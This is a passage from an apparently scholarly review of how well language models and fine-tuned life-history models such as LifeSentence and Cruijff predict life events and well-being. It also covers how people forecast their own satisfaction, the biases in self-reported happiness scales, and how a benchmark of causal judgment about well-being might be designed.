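LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting both what would happen and when. Liu and colleagues describe this as a threefold improvement on the best competitors, but LifeSentence's score of 35.3% is about 2.4 times the best competing score of 15.0%.

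Part of the advantage in timing may come from how the models predicted ages. The competitors used regressions, which tend towards the average. If the next event is equally likely to happen at 30 or 36, a regression predicts 33 and is always wrong, while a model that picks one of the two ages is right half the time. The neural networks also had to place each event at least half a year after the previous one, although several events can fall in the same year. On average, LifeSentence's predicted ages were closer to the true ages too, so some of the advantage is probably real.

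Some of LifeSentence's lead may come from receiving more information than the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the language model had already learned from general text. LifeSentence received the names of occupations and illnesses and the full yearly history of income and satisfaction. XGBoost received a summary, with counts of past events and only the latest income and satisfaction figures. The neural networks received only the types of events, the ages at which they happened, and the person's sex and year of birth.

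Many of the events are predictable for reasons that have little to do with how well someone's life goes. For example, people who start military service later leave it, and the researchers assigned a retirement at 67 to anyone with no record of early retirement. LifeSentence did well on such events, while divorce was hard for every model to predict. The list of possible events leaves out moving house, so LifeSentence could not learn what tends to follow a move to a new city.

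LifeSentence's predictions were less accurate over longer periods. When it had to predict the events in the rest of someone's recorded life, 23 years on average, its list needed about eight insertions, deletions or substitutions to match the true one, compared with about 20 for XGBoost. When it was told which kind of event was coming and asked only for the timing, it was off by 4.2 years on average. That may be accurate enough to describe a typical life, but it would not help someone decide whether to have a child now or in three years.

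### Life satisfaction in the German panel

LifeSentence's results on life satisfaction are much more limited. In one task, the model received a person's whole list of events and had to fill in the missing yearly figures, including life satisfaction from 0 to 10. This is reconstruction rather than forecasting, because the model could use events that happened after the year it was filling in.

Liu and colleagues report the life-satisfaction result as an average curve for the years around a medical diagnosis. People's life satisfaction fell modestly after the diagnosis. LifeSentence's estimates also fell, but they were too high throughout. Liu and colleagues give no figure for how accurately it estimated any one person's satisfaction, and its 35.3% success rate on events doesn't show how well it would do on well-being.

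A model can match the average curve without predicting how each person's satisfaction will change. Suppose one person's satisfaction falls by 2 points after a diagnosis and another's rises by 1. A model that predicts a fall of half a point for both matches the average exactly but is off by 1.5 points for each person.

The model could have learned the fall in satisfaction from the panel, because it was trained to fill in the yearly figures for thousands of other people in it. Liu and colleagues point out that they gave the model no rule linking particular events to particular outcomes, but the curve still doesn't show that general text had taught it how illness affects people. They acknowledge a similar uncertainty about the gap between men's and women's incomes, which the model also reproduced. It may have learned the gap from the panel or picked up a stereotype in its earlier training.

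LifeSentence also writes a single future for each person, without a reliable estimate of how likely it is. Liu and colleagues say the model needs such estimates before anyone applies it to individuals. Without them, the model can't show how likely a choice is to turn out badly.

### Books of life

In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned Dutch population records into text summaries of 6 million lives, called "books of life", and used them to fine-tune a language model, Cruijff, to predict fertility. Its predictions were more accurate than a simple demographic benchmark. Adding a decision-tree model's predictions to the books improved accuracy further, which suggests that Cruijff had missed useful information that the decision-tree model could extract from the same kind of records. An earlier system, life2vec, learned signals that predicted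 death and other outcomes from the records of six million Danes, without starting from a pretrained language model.

Population registers can be used to predict who will have a child, but they are a poor source for predicting whether parents will be glad they did, because they don't normally record how people feel. Even for predicting births, a survey can be more useful. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), cited by Cantrell and colleagues, reports that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did, mainly because the survey had asked people about their plans for having children. A chatbot that asks a user what they want may therefore learn something that even a complete official record would not contain.

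### A trained predictor and a chatbot's judgment

LifeSentence and Cruijff are language models that each learned from thousands or millions of real life histories, in the same form as those they later had to predict. When people ask a chatbot about their lives, it has only its general training and whatever they type. The success of a fine-tuned model shows that a language model can learn usable patterns from life histories, but not that it has this knowledge without that training.

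Testing a chatbot's own judgment would mean giving an ordinary model the same records, without further training, and scoring its predictions for the same people. LifeSentence was not compared with such a model. If the untuned model came close to the tuned one, much of the tuned model's accuracy would be due to its earlier training on general text. If the untuned model did no better than a simple rule, the tuned model must have learned the patterns mostly from the panel data.

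The German data would suit this test well. Data protection rules keep the individual records private, so a model's training data is unlikely to include them, although it may include many papers about the panel's average results. Participants have also been asked to forecast their own life satisfaction, which would provide a human comparison. Cantrell and colleagues' approach could provide the other benchmark by measuring how much a single earlier answer predicts.

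### Average effects and individual futures

An untuned model that did badly on this test could still give good advice. Advice depends on the difference a choice makes, and that difference can be valuable even if it explains very little of how people's lives vary.

Imagine that a company assigns 2,000 employees by lottery, half to an office near their friends and half to one that pays more. A year later, the first group reports an average satisfaction of 7.2 and the second 6.8. Answers overall have a standard deviation of 2 points, as they do in many surveys. The share of the variation that the choice of office explains is:

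R² = (share in each office)² × (difference in averages)² / (standard deviation)²

R² = 0.5² × 0.4² / 2² = 0.01

Knowing which office someone got barely helps predict how satisfied they will be. If we picked one person from each office at random, the one near their friends would be more satisfied only about 56% of the time. But the difference of 0.4 points is more than four times its standard error, so the company could be confident that being near friends had raised satisfaction on average. A chatbot that recommended the office near friends to someone like these employees would be giving sound advice, even if it could not predict which of them would thrive.

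This defence covers only average effects. The average could be wrong for a particular employee, who may have few friends or heavy debts. Working out who benefits from which office would take more data, because the researchers would have to compare smaller groups. The low R² means that a model can fail to predict individuals and still be right about the average effect, but it is not evidence that the model is right.

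Accurate predictions don't prove that a language model's judgments about well-being are right. In Cantrell and colleagues' results for height, a regression that used only a child's sex and height for their age at 9 predicted height at 15 as well as the best of the thousands of models. The regression works because tall children tend to become tall teenagers regardless of what anyone decides, so nobody could use it to help a child grow taller.

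Life satisfaction also persists to some degree. A model could correctly predict that a dissatisfied employee will still be fairly dissatisfied a year after moving to either of two offices, even if it couldn't predict which office would be better for them.

A judge can also rank two strangers correctly without that knowledge. Much of what helps, such as their past satisfaction, health and temperament, is the same whichever office a person chooses.

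## Predicting what life events and choices do to well-being

Someone choosing between two offices wants to know how satisfied they would be in each. Researchers can't observe the same person in both at once, so they compare people in different situations. Whether the comparison shows a causal effect depends on how those people came to be in those situations.

### Selection into marriage and income

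Married people report higher life satisfaction on average than single people, but some of them would have been more satisfied anyway. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, cite earlier panel research showing that happier people are more likely to marry. The gap between the two groups therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of marrying + gap there would have been without the marriages

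Suppose married people average 7.6 for life satisfaction and single people 7.0, but the married people would have averaged 7.4 had they stayed single. Selection then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap, and marrying adds only 0.2. A language model that had learned the gap perfectly and treated it as the effect of marrying would predict three times the real benefit. Treating the satisfaction gap between rich and poor people as the effect of a pay rise can lead to the same kind of overestimate.

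Following the same people over time removes some of the selection effect, but the estimate still depends on the starting point. In German panel data, satisfaction is about 0.25 points higher in the year before a wedding, and 0.35 points higher in the year after, than it was several years before the wedding. Marriage therefore seems to add 0.1 points when measured from the year before and 0.35 when measured from several years before, though some of the 0.35 surely comes from having met the partner.

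### How well people forecast their own satisfaction

A model's errors in predicting how life events affect well-being are hard to interpret without knowing how well people predict the same thing. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which also supplied the life histories for LifeSentence, offers a human baseline. From 1991 to 2004, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how they expected to feel in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither question mentioned any event, so the wording did not prompt a new widow to think about her loss when making her forecast.

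Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person's forecast from the first interview after an event with the satisfaction that person reported five years later. They measured both as changes from the same person's answers more than three years before the event, so that general optimism wouldn't be mistaken for a misjudgment about an event such as marriage. The table gives their revised estimates, published in 2019, in points on the 11-point scale. A negative error means that people were too pessimistic.

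| Event | Change in satisfaction, first year | Change forecast for five years later | Actual change five years later | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

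The errors for widowhood and unemployment are well established, while those for disability and marriage are less certain. The errors for separation and divorce are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and people who left a partner correctly expected to recover.

Much of the error seems to come from adaptation, the return of reported well-being towards its earlier level after a good or bad event. Odermatt and Stutzer calculated how much of it people had failed to foresee:

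unforeseen share = (forecast change − later change) / (first-year change − later change)

For widowhood, the unforeseen share is (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017), or about 50%, so widowed people expected about half of the recovery that followed. The share was 33% for unemployment, 56% for disability, and 48% for marriage, where adaptation means that the initial rise fades.

Widowed people could also have been too pessimistic because they unexpectedly met new partners. Odermatt and Stutzer checked this by looking at people who stayed widowed for at least five years. This group's error was almost identical, at −0.63, so unexpected new partners can't explain the pessimism. People who remained disabled also underestimated their later satisfaction. Those who stayed unemployed did not, because their satisfaction hadn't recovered. This last group was small, but its result suggests that people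 may not get used to everything.

Gloomy people might also be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make the unemployed look like poor forecasters. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore examined 358 people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed. Their forecasting error was −0.49, more than twice the error for unemployment in general.

An important limitation of the forecasts as a baseline for advice is that people made them after the event, when they already knew how it felt, whereas someone deciding whether to marry has to forecast beforehand. The survey also always asked about current satisfaction first, and some people may have just adjusted that answer a little to make their forecast. But if this fully explained the errors in the forecasts, those made after separation should also have been too pessimistic.

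The same table shows that predicting no effect from any event after five years would be more accurate, on average, than people's own forecasts. Across the six events, this simple rule misses by an average of 0.10 points, while the forecasts miss by 0.23. The rule does better for every event except disability. It is easy to pick a good rule once the results are known, but the idea that people return to a stable level of happiness dates from the 1970s. A language model could therefore beat most people at this task by repeating that well-known idea, without knowing anything about how widowhood differs from disability.

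### Experiments with known effects

The best tests of causal judgment use events assigned at random, as in the Tongan migration lottery. Three other studies cover money, neighbourhoods and major personal decisions.

The economists Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference did not fade. But it was small, roughly 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, which is less than a tenth of a point if answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller. A prize differs from a better-paid job because the winners didn't have to work longer hours or leave their friends to get it.

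Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment that began in the 1990s, used a lottery to offer housing vouchers to families in very poor neighbourhoods. Some families could use their voucher only in areas with little poverty. Ten to fifteen years later, adults who had received an offer were no better off financially than those who hadn't, but they were happier. Researchers estimated that reducing neighbourhood poverty by 13 percentage points raised well-being by about as much as the usual gap between people whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year. That comparison uses the ordinary association between income and well-being, so an extra $13,000 might not have had the same effect. The families were also leaving places with severe poverty and crime, so we can infer little from their results about an employee choosing between two pleasant cities.

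The economist Steven Levitt studied thousands of people who tossed a virtual coin on a website to help them decide questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Among those facing important decisions, people whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one and were happier six months later. Of the three studies, this is the closest to the questions that people ask chatbots. But the volunteers were already undecided, so the result doesn't suggest that contented people should quit their jobs. The study also covers only six months and relies on those who answered the follow-up survey.

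Smaller experiments test everyday advice. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the preregistered ones, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis plan before seeing the results. This prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Only 48 papers qualified, according to Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny*. Folk and Dunn found evidence of a benefit from practising gratitude, being sociable, spending money on others and receiving cash, but no clear evidence of one from volunteering, random acts of kindness or meditation. They found no preregistered experiments on exercise or time in nature.

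The effects that held up are small and mostly short-lived. In one experiment with more than 900 students, those who expressed gratitude were happier and more satisfied the next day, but it is unclear how long this lasted. Dunn compares the typical benefit to a diet on which people lose about four pounds.

The review may also be too strict. Simon Goldberg, a psychologist who studies meditation, objects that it left out hundreds of studies, including those of people with depression or anxiety. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre about a companion review, says that preregistration does not make a bad study good and that researchers can combine small studies. But Folk and Dunn's case against the older work also rests on sample size. Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* reports that 95% of the meditation, exercise and nature studies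 they examined had too few participants by current standards. Strict selection is an advantage for someone building a test, because a model shouldn't be marked wrong for disagreeing with a result that may itself be wrong.

Even substantial interventions typically have small effects on well-being. Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a commentary on the annual report of that name, estimates that cash transfers to people in extreme poverty raise well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and that Facebook lowered it by the same amount some 20 years ago. The Happier Lives Institute also notes that experiments in which people give up social media have produced inconsistent results. A test should therefore leave that question out for now.

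### What language models have forecast so far

A search of the literature found no study that scores language models' predictions of how life events affect well-being or how people will feel after them. The closest work tests models on other kinds of effects.

The most thorough example is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). The economist Eva Vivalt gave models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. Typical questions were how much a discount would raise purchases or a tutoring program would raise test scores. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt scored each model only on results that became public after its training data ended. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but only 862 of them, from 21 papers, could fairly test the newest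 model, GPT-6 Astra.

The table gives the mean squared error on those 862 questions, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, so that lower is better.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of the better simple rule, even though the rule uses results that nobody had when the models made their forecasts. The models' predicted effects were also about the right size. When the newest models' forecasts were 1 standard deviation higher, the measured effects were roughly 0.86 to 0.90 higher. In earlier tests on opinion experiments, predicted effects were too large by a factor of two or more.

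The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. LifeSentence lacked reliable uncertainty estimates.

This skill may not carry over to well-being. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small compared with the effect of a tutoring program but larger than the effect of winning $100,000 in the Swedish lotteries. A model could match that accuracy and still get the sign of many well-being effects wrong. One of the 36 papers is about whether conversations with AI reduce loneliness, but most cover subjects such as patent drafting, property taxes and job search. Vivalt does not report separate results for well-being.

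The models also had more information than a chatbot usually gets from, say, someone who writes three sentences about a job offer. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A few of the plans included pilot results. The study had no human forecasts of the same results, so it can't show whether the models did better than experts.

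Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially difficult to predict, which is discouraging for advice about families and relationships. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

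*Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) simulated 10,000 people from early adulthood onwards to estimate how resilience training would affect their life outcomes. To check the simulation, the paper compared its correlations with those found in earlier research. More resilient simulated people had a 13% lower risk of death, in line with real studies, and accumulated 24% more wealth, compared with about 10% higher lifetime earnings in earlier research. Neither comparison tests whether the training itself improves outcomes, since resilient people may live longer because they were healthier to begin with.

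### A test of causal judgment

Researchers could build a direct test mostly from the experiments on well-being. They would write pairs of options whose effects are known and describe each as it would look to someone about to choose. They would then ask the model which option leads to higher reported well-being and by how much, with a range for the estimate.

| Option A | Option B | Result |
|---|---|---|
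| Act in an outgoing way for a week | Act in a quiet and modest way for a week | Better mood with A |
| Write a letter of gratitude | Write about how the week went | Better mood with A |
| Copy a smiling face | Grip a pen in the teeth to force a smile | Better mood with A only |
| Do kind things for others for four weeks | List daily activities | No difference |
| Spend a small sum on someone else | Spend it on oneself | Happier with A |
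| Make a major change when undecided | Keep things as they are | Happier with A after six months |

The last row comes from Levitt's study. The spending result comes from research that *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* reports an attempt to replicate. The other results come from the preregistered experiments.

Some of these options sound alike but have different effects. Spending money on others seems to make people happier, but a month of kind acts did not. The experiment with unicorns and dragons could not provide such cases. If a model predicts the same benefit for both, it is probably relying on how similar they sound.

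Option A wins nearly every comparison in the table, as it would in most collections of published experiments, because researchers tend to test things they expect to work. Vivalt's sample also had relatively few negative results. A model that always favoured the active option would do well without understanding any of the experiments. The test should therefore vary the order of the options and include plenty of popular ideas that failed.

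Scoring the sign is simple, but it makes sense only where the measured effect is clearly different from zero. If the true effect is close to zero, its measured sign is largely luck. The test should score size as well, which matters whenever the better option costs money. Measured effects contain noise, so even a perfect forecast will miss them slightly. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the expected noise:

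adjusted error = (forecast − measured effect)² − (standard error)²

If an experiment measures an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, a forecast of 0.16 has an adjusted error of 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011. A perfect forecaster's adjusted errors would average zero over many experiments. Without the correction, a model tested on small, noisy experiments would look worse than an equally accurate model tested on large ones.

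Contamination is a greater obstacle, because Levitt's coin tosses and the Swedish lotteries have been widely discussed for years and any recent model has probably read about them. Correct answers would therefore prove little. Changing the names and places in the description would not help much, since a coin toss about quitting a job is easy to recognise.

New material is therefore the safest for testing. Vivalt searched papers, seminar abstracts, slides and press coverage, and excluded any study whose results had leaked early. She also asked the models to report any results they had memorized. They reported none for the studies she kept, but they did report results from some she had already excluded, which shows that these checks are necessary.

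The Global Happiness Megastudy may provide suitable data. Its organizers plan to test short interventions on at least 30,000 volunteers around the world, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What makes us happy?*. Sample, in *Global happiness study to find what gives us a boost*, reports that it covers seven categories of intervention with three or four approaches in each, or 21 to 28 in all. Researchers could collect forecasts from models before the results appear. But short exercises are very different from marriages and careers. Testing forecasts about decisions that large would mean waiting for new lotteries for visas, housing or jobs, and then waiting years to see how people's lives turn out.

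Lay people and well-being researchers should answer the same questions as the model, using the same descriptions. The comparison with lay people matters most to users, who would often ask a friend if they didn't ask a chatbot. The researchers' accuracy would show how well anyone can currently predict these outcomes. A model could do worse than the researchers and still be worth consulting, since few people can ask a well-being researcher.

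### Twenty-eight correct answers out of forty

Suppose that a model picks the better option in 28 of 40 pairs, or 70%. If it were only guessing, the chance of getting at least 28 right would be:

P(28 or more) = Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, summed from k = 28 to 40 ≈ 0.008

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 40 right. A result this good would happen by luck less than once in a hundred tests, so guessing is a poor explanation. (The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If ten of them came from one experiment, the evidence would be weaker.)

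But beating a coin flip is a very low standard. Suppose the rule "choose the active option" is right in 27 of the same 40 pairs, and the model and the rule disagree in nine. Because one option in each pair is better, either the model or the rule is right in each disagreement. Totals of 28 and 27 then mean that the model is right in five of the nine and the rule in four. If the two were equally accurate, the model would have a 50% chance of being right in at least five. The result that looked convincing against guessing is therefore no evidence that the model predicts better than the rule.

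The comparison with the one-line rule matters more because a user can apply that rule without a model. The model adds something only if it recognises the cases where the rule fails, such as the month of kind acts that made no difference.

Forty pairs are also too few to detect a useful advantage. Suppose a model is right on 70% of pairs and the rule on 60%, and they disagree on 30%. The table shows the chance that the model would win at least the number of disagreements expected from these rates if the two were actually equally good.

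| Pairs in the test | Pairs on which they disagree | Model right | Rule right | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.007 |

A test would need at least 100 pairs, and preferably 200, to detect a ten-point advantage. That is a large number for a field in which Folk and Dunn found only 48 preregistered papers. Researchers could use fewer pairs by concentrating on those where the rule and common sense are likely to be wrong, as long as they don't then treat the score as the model's accuracy on ordinary decisions.

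### Trials that follow people after AI advice

Another approach is to give people advice and see how they fare, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where most people reported following GPT-4o's advice but were no better off. Such a trial tests the recommendation together with the conversation and whatever the person did afterwards. Good advice may show no benefit if people carry it out badly, and 20 minutes of sympathetic attention may lift someone's mood even if the advice is poor. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students, found that loneliness fell faster among those who received AI support, which could reflect either good judgment or just having the support. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, but every group used one, so the trial could not compare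 AI advice with none. To isolate the model's judgment, researchers would have to keep the conversation the same and randomise whether the chatbot recommends the option the model favours or the other one. They could do this ethically only with people who, like Levitt's volunteers, find the two options about equally attractive.

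## Errors that models and self-reports share

### The circularity argument

Models and self-reports may contain the same mistakes, which makes it circular to score one against the other. The argument has five steps:

1. Language models learn about well-being mostly from what people say about their lives, whether in forum posts, in memoirs or in research that relies on surveys.
2. In nearly every test of a model's judgments about well-being, the yardstick (the measure that researchers score the model against) is also what people say about their lives.
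3. Some mistakes may appear in both. Someone who overrates how much a prestigious job adds to their life may do so in a forum post and again in a survey.
4. A model that has learned such a mistake will agree with the survey, and the test will record a success.
5. Agreement with self-reports therefore can't show, on its own, that a model is right about how well people's lives go.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on step 3. If self-reports contain few mistakes, or if models don't learn those mistakes, agreement is still good evidence. The argument also doesn't show that any model is wrong. Mistakes in self-reports can raise a bad model's score, but they can also lower a good model's score, because a model that judges correctly loses points wherever the survey answers are wrong.

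### Two models with the same score

A little algebra shows how much a shared error could hide. Let T be a person's actual well-being and S an error that appears both in what people write and in what they tell surveys. Suppose that T and S are independent, and that every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The person's report, R, is:

R = 0.7T + 0.6S + noise

Squaring the weights shows that 49% of the variation in reports comes from well-being, 36% from the shared error and the remaining 15% from noise. These weights are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

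Now take two models. Model A knows nothing about well-being and has learned only the error, with a weight of 0.7. Model B has learned only about well-being, with a weight of 0.6. The rest of each model's predictions is noise. To find a model's correlation with the reports, we multiply the weights on whatever the two have in common:

correlation of A with R = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

correlation of B with R = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

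The two models get the same score, and surveying more people would not separate them. A third measure could, if it reflects well-being and doesn't contain the shared error. Suppose this measure is 0.5T plus independent noise. Model A's correlation with it is 0, and model B's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With 400 people, chance would typically shift these correlations by about 0.05, so the difference would be easy to see.

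The third measure works only if it is free of the shared error. If it were 0.5T + 0.4S plus noise, model A would score 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

| | Correlation with reports | Correlation with a third measure free of the error | Correlation with a third measure that contains the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (knows only the error) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Model B (knows only well-being) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

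Researchers could also use a third measure with independent errors to compare a model with self-reports. Self-reports would correlate with it at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Model B's correlation of 0.30 is 86% of that, which matches the ratio of its weight on well-being (0.6) to the self-reports' weight (0.7). The third measure's weight (0.5) cancels out of the ratio, so researchers wouldn't need to know how accurate the measure is. A model with a higher correlation than the self-reports would be tracking well-being more closely than they do.

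### Making a good impression

A model can share an error with self-reports only if it can predict that error from a person's profile or from what people generally write. For example, if married people choose high ratings more often than single people with the same well-being, a model could learn this habit and raise its score by reproducing it. High ratings that people choose for no discernible reason add noise to the self-reports and lower every model's score.

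A model might learn social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People may tell an interviewer that their marriage is fine because they would be embarrassed to say otherwise. How a survey collects its answers can affect the results. The economists Gabriella Conti and Stephen Pudney studied job satisfaction questions in a British panel study that used more than one interview method (*Survey Design and the Analysis of Satisfaction*, 2011). They found that seemingly minor differences in design were enough to distort conclusions, particularly about how men and women differ.

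A model would plausibly inherit some of this bias, because people also write for an audience. Wedding speeches and obituaries leave out much of what went badly. Anonymous forums probably overrepresent it, since people often go there to complain, so it is hard to say in which direction the training text as a whole is biased.

There is some evidence that models favour desirable answers about themselves. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha and colleagues gave models a personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they saw at once. When the models saw more questions, which made it clearer that this was a personality test, their answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.2 human standard deviations. But models may not show the same bias when they predict somebody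 else's satisfaction.

### National habits

People in different countries may also differ in which scores they consider good. Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez found that countries' average well-being answers are related to the pass mark in their schools (cited in Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*). Presumably, a 5 out of 10 seems like a failure to someone who grew up needing a 6 to pass, but not to someone who needed only a 5.

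General-purpose models don't seem to have learned much about national habits in answering surveys. When they predicted life satisfaction around the world, they made countries look too similar, so any such habits would have lowered their scores. A model is more likely to pick up these habits if researchers fine-tune it on survey answers or correct it with national averages. Its predictions will then match the survey better whether the averages differ because of how people live or because of how they use the rating scale.

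### The same feeling, different numbers

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that people answering a well-being question first consider how they feel and then decide how to turn the feeling into a number. Economists call the second step a reporting function. Two people with different reporting functions can feel the same and give different answers.

Benjamin, Heffetz and their colleagues tried to measure these differences in how people use rating scales. They asked about 3,350 American online workers to rate the same items. In one task, people rated how dark three grey circles were from 0 to 100. In another, they rated short descriptions of situations, such as having a certain ability to remember things. Because everyone rated the same circles, consistent differences between people's ratings of them come mainly from how they use the scale, although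 some screens are brighter than others.

People who gave higher numbers to the circles and other shapes also gave slightly higher numbers to their own lives, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was higher for the written situations, at 0.39, but this may be partly because people filled in missing details from their own lives.

Most of the pattern came from two habits. Some people choose higher numbers than others overall, and some spread their answers over more of the scale. These habits varied with age, income, employment, marital status, education and religiousness. The profiles researchers give models usually include several of these traits, so a model could learn that certain groups report higher satisfaction even though part of the difference comes only from how they use the scale.

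For life satisfaction, this shared error seems to be small. Differences in scale use within groups were large compared with differences between groups, and a model can't predict the within-group differences from a profile. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for scale use, the links between life satisfaction and people's characteristics barely changed, but several links with anxiety did change. This is because groups use the scale in similar ways around 70 out of 100, near the average for life satisfaction, and differ more around 55, near the average for the anxiety question.

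The adjustment corrects only for habits that affect every kind of question, which account for about three fifths of the variation in scale use. People may have other habits that apply only to questions about life satisfaction. The sample was also not representative of Americans. But a check using height supported the method. When people rated how tall they were from 0 to 100, the standardised association between their ratings and their height in feet and inches rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the adjustment.

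Adjusting for response errors and for differences in how people use the scale cut the variance of well-being answers by more than half, with about four fifths of the reduction coming from response errors. People's actual satisfaction therefore seems to vary much less than their answers do, which may partly explain why models' predictions also vary less than people's answers.

### A scale that moves

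A person's reporting function can also change over time. The forum post *Shifts in subjective well being scales* gives the example of someone who rates their well-being at 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that shows them how much better life can be. They now think of themselves as 8 out of 50. If the survey still offers only 0 to 10, their answer will fall even though their life is no worse.

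Shifts in how people use the rating scale could affect several results that researchers would use to test a model. The Tongan migrants may really have become less happy, or life in New Zealand may have changed their idea of a happy life. Widowed people may really recover within five years, or some of them may now give a 7 to a life they would once have rated lower. Benjamin and colleagues warn that changes in scale use can look like adaptation.

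A model would very probably make this error too. Its training data includes claims that people recover from bereavement, and much of that literature rests on survey answers. If the model predicts a full recovery, its prediction will match the panel data whatever caused the answers to rise. But people sometimes write that they had not realised how unhappy they were until they left a job or a marriage. Survey scores don't include that information, so a model trained on such accounts could in principle correct for a shift that the survey misses.

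### Steps of unequal size

Researchers who average people's answers assume that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 3 to 4 improves a life as much as going from 8 to 9. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this assumption has no good grounds and that many findings depend on it.

Suppose a company compares employees' satisfaction in two offices. In the office near their friends, half of the employees answer 4 and half answer 10. In the office with higher pay, a fifth answer 6 and the rest answer 7. Suppose also that each step below 7 represents twice as large a difference in satisfaction as each step above it. If 7 and the answers above it keep their values, an answer of 6 counts as 5 and an answer of 4 counts as 1.

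| | Near friends | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal steps | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7.0 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8 |
| Average with double steps below 7 | (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 |

The two offices swap rank, although no employee has changed their answer. This can happen because one group's answers are much more spread out than the other's. With three possible answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", the data alone can show which group is happier on average only if nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. Real groups almost never meet these conditions.

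In an empirical appendix to the paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings and showed that none of them holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One is that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Average happiness fell slightly, but its spread also narrowed, so stretching the lower end of the scale turns the fall into a rise. The nine also include the effects of marriage, disability and the Moving to Opportunity housing vouchers, which would all be natural tests of a model's causal judgment. Where the data allowed, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way, and found each time that they do not.

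That a finding can be reversed does not mean that anyone uses the scale in the way required to reverse it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, therefore measured how people do use it. They showed 1,127 people in the US and the UK a line with a movable marker for each answer from 0 to 10 and asked them to space the markers as they had understood the scale. The researchers then calculated how uneven the steps were:

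C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the example of the two offices, C is only about 0.09. The respondents' average was about 0.17, so ordinary ways of using the scale would be enough to reverse that invented result. About 36% of respondents said they wanted equal steps, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower averages. In one of them, the researchers compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

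Kaiser and Lepinteur applied the measure to 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. If the steps can have any spacing, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. With plausible spacing, meaning a C of up to 0.2, the share falls to about 25%. Almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level can change sign with plausible spacing. Results from natural experiments and randomised trials were harder to reverse than other results.

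This answers much of Bond and Lang's objection for judgments about which of two options is better. Researchers can test a model's judgment against the signs of well-established effects without worrying much about uneven spacing between scale points. They should avoid borderline results, since about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under plausible spacing.

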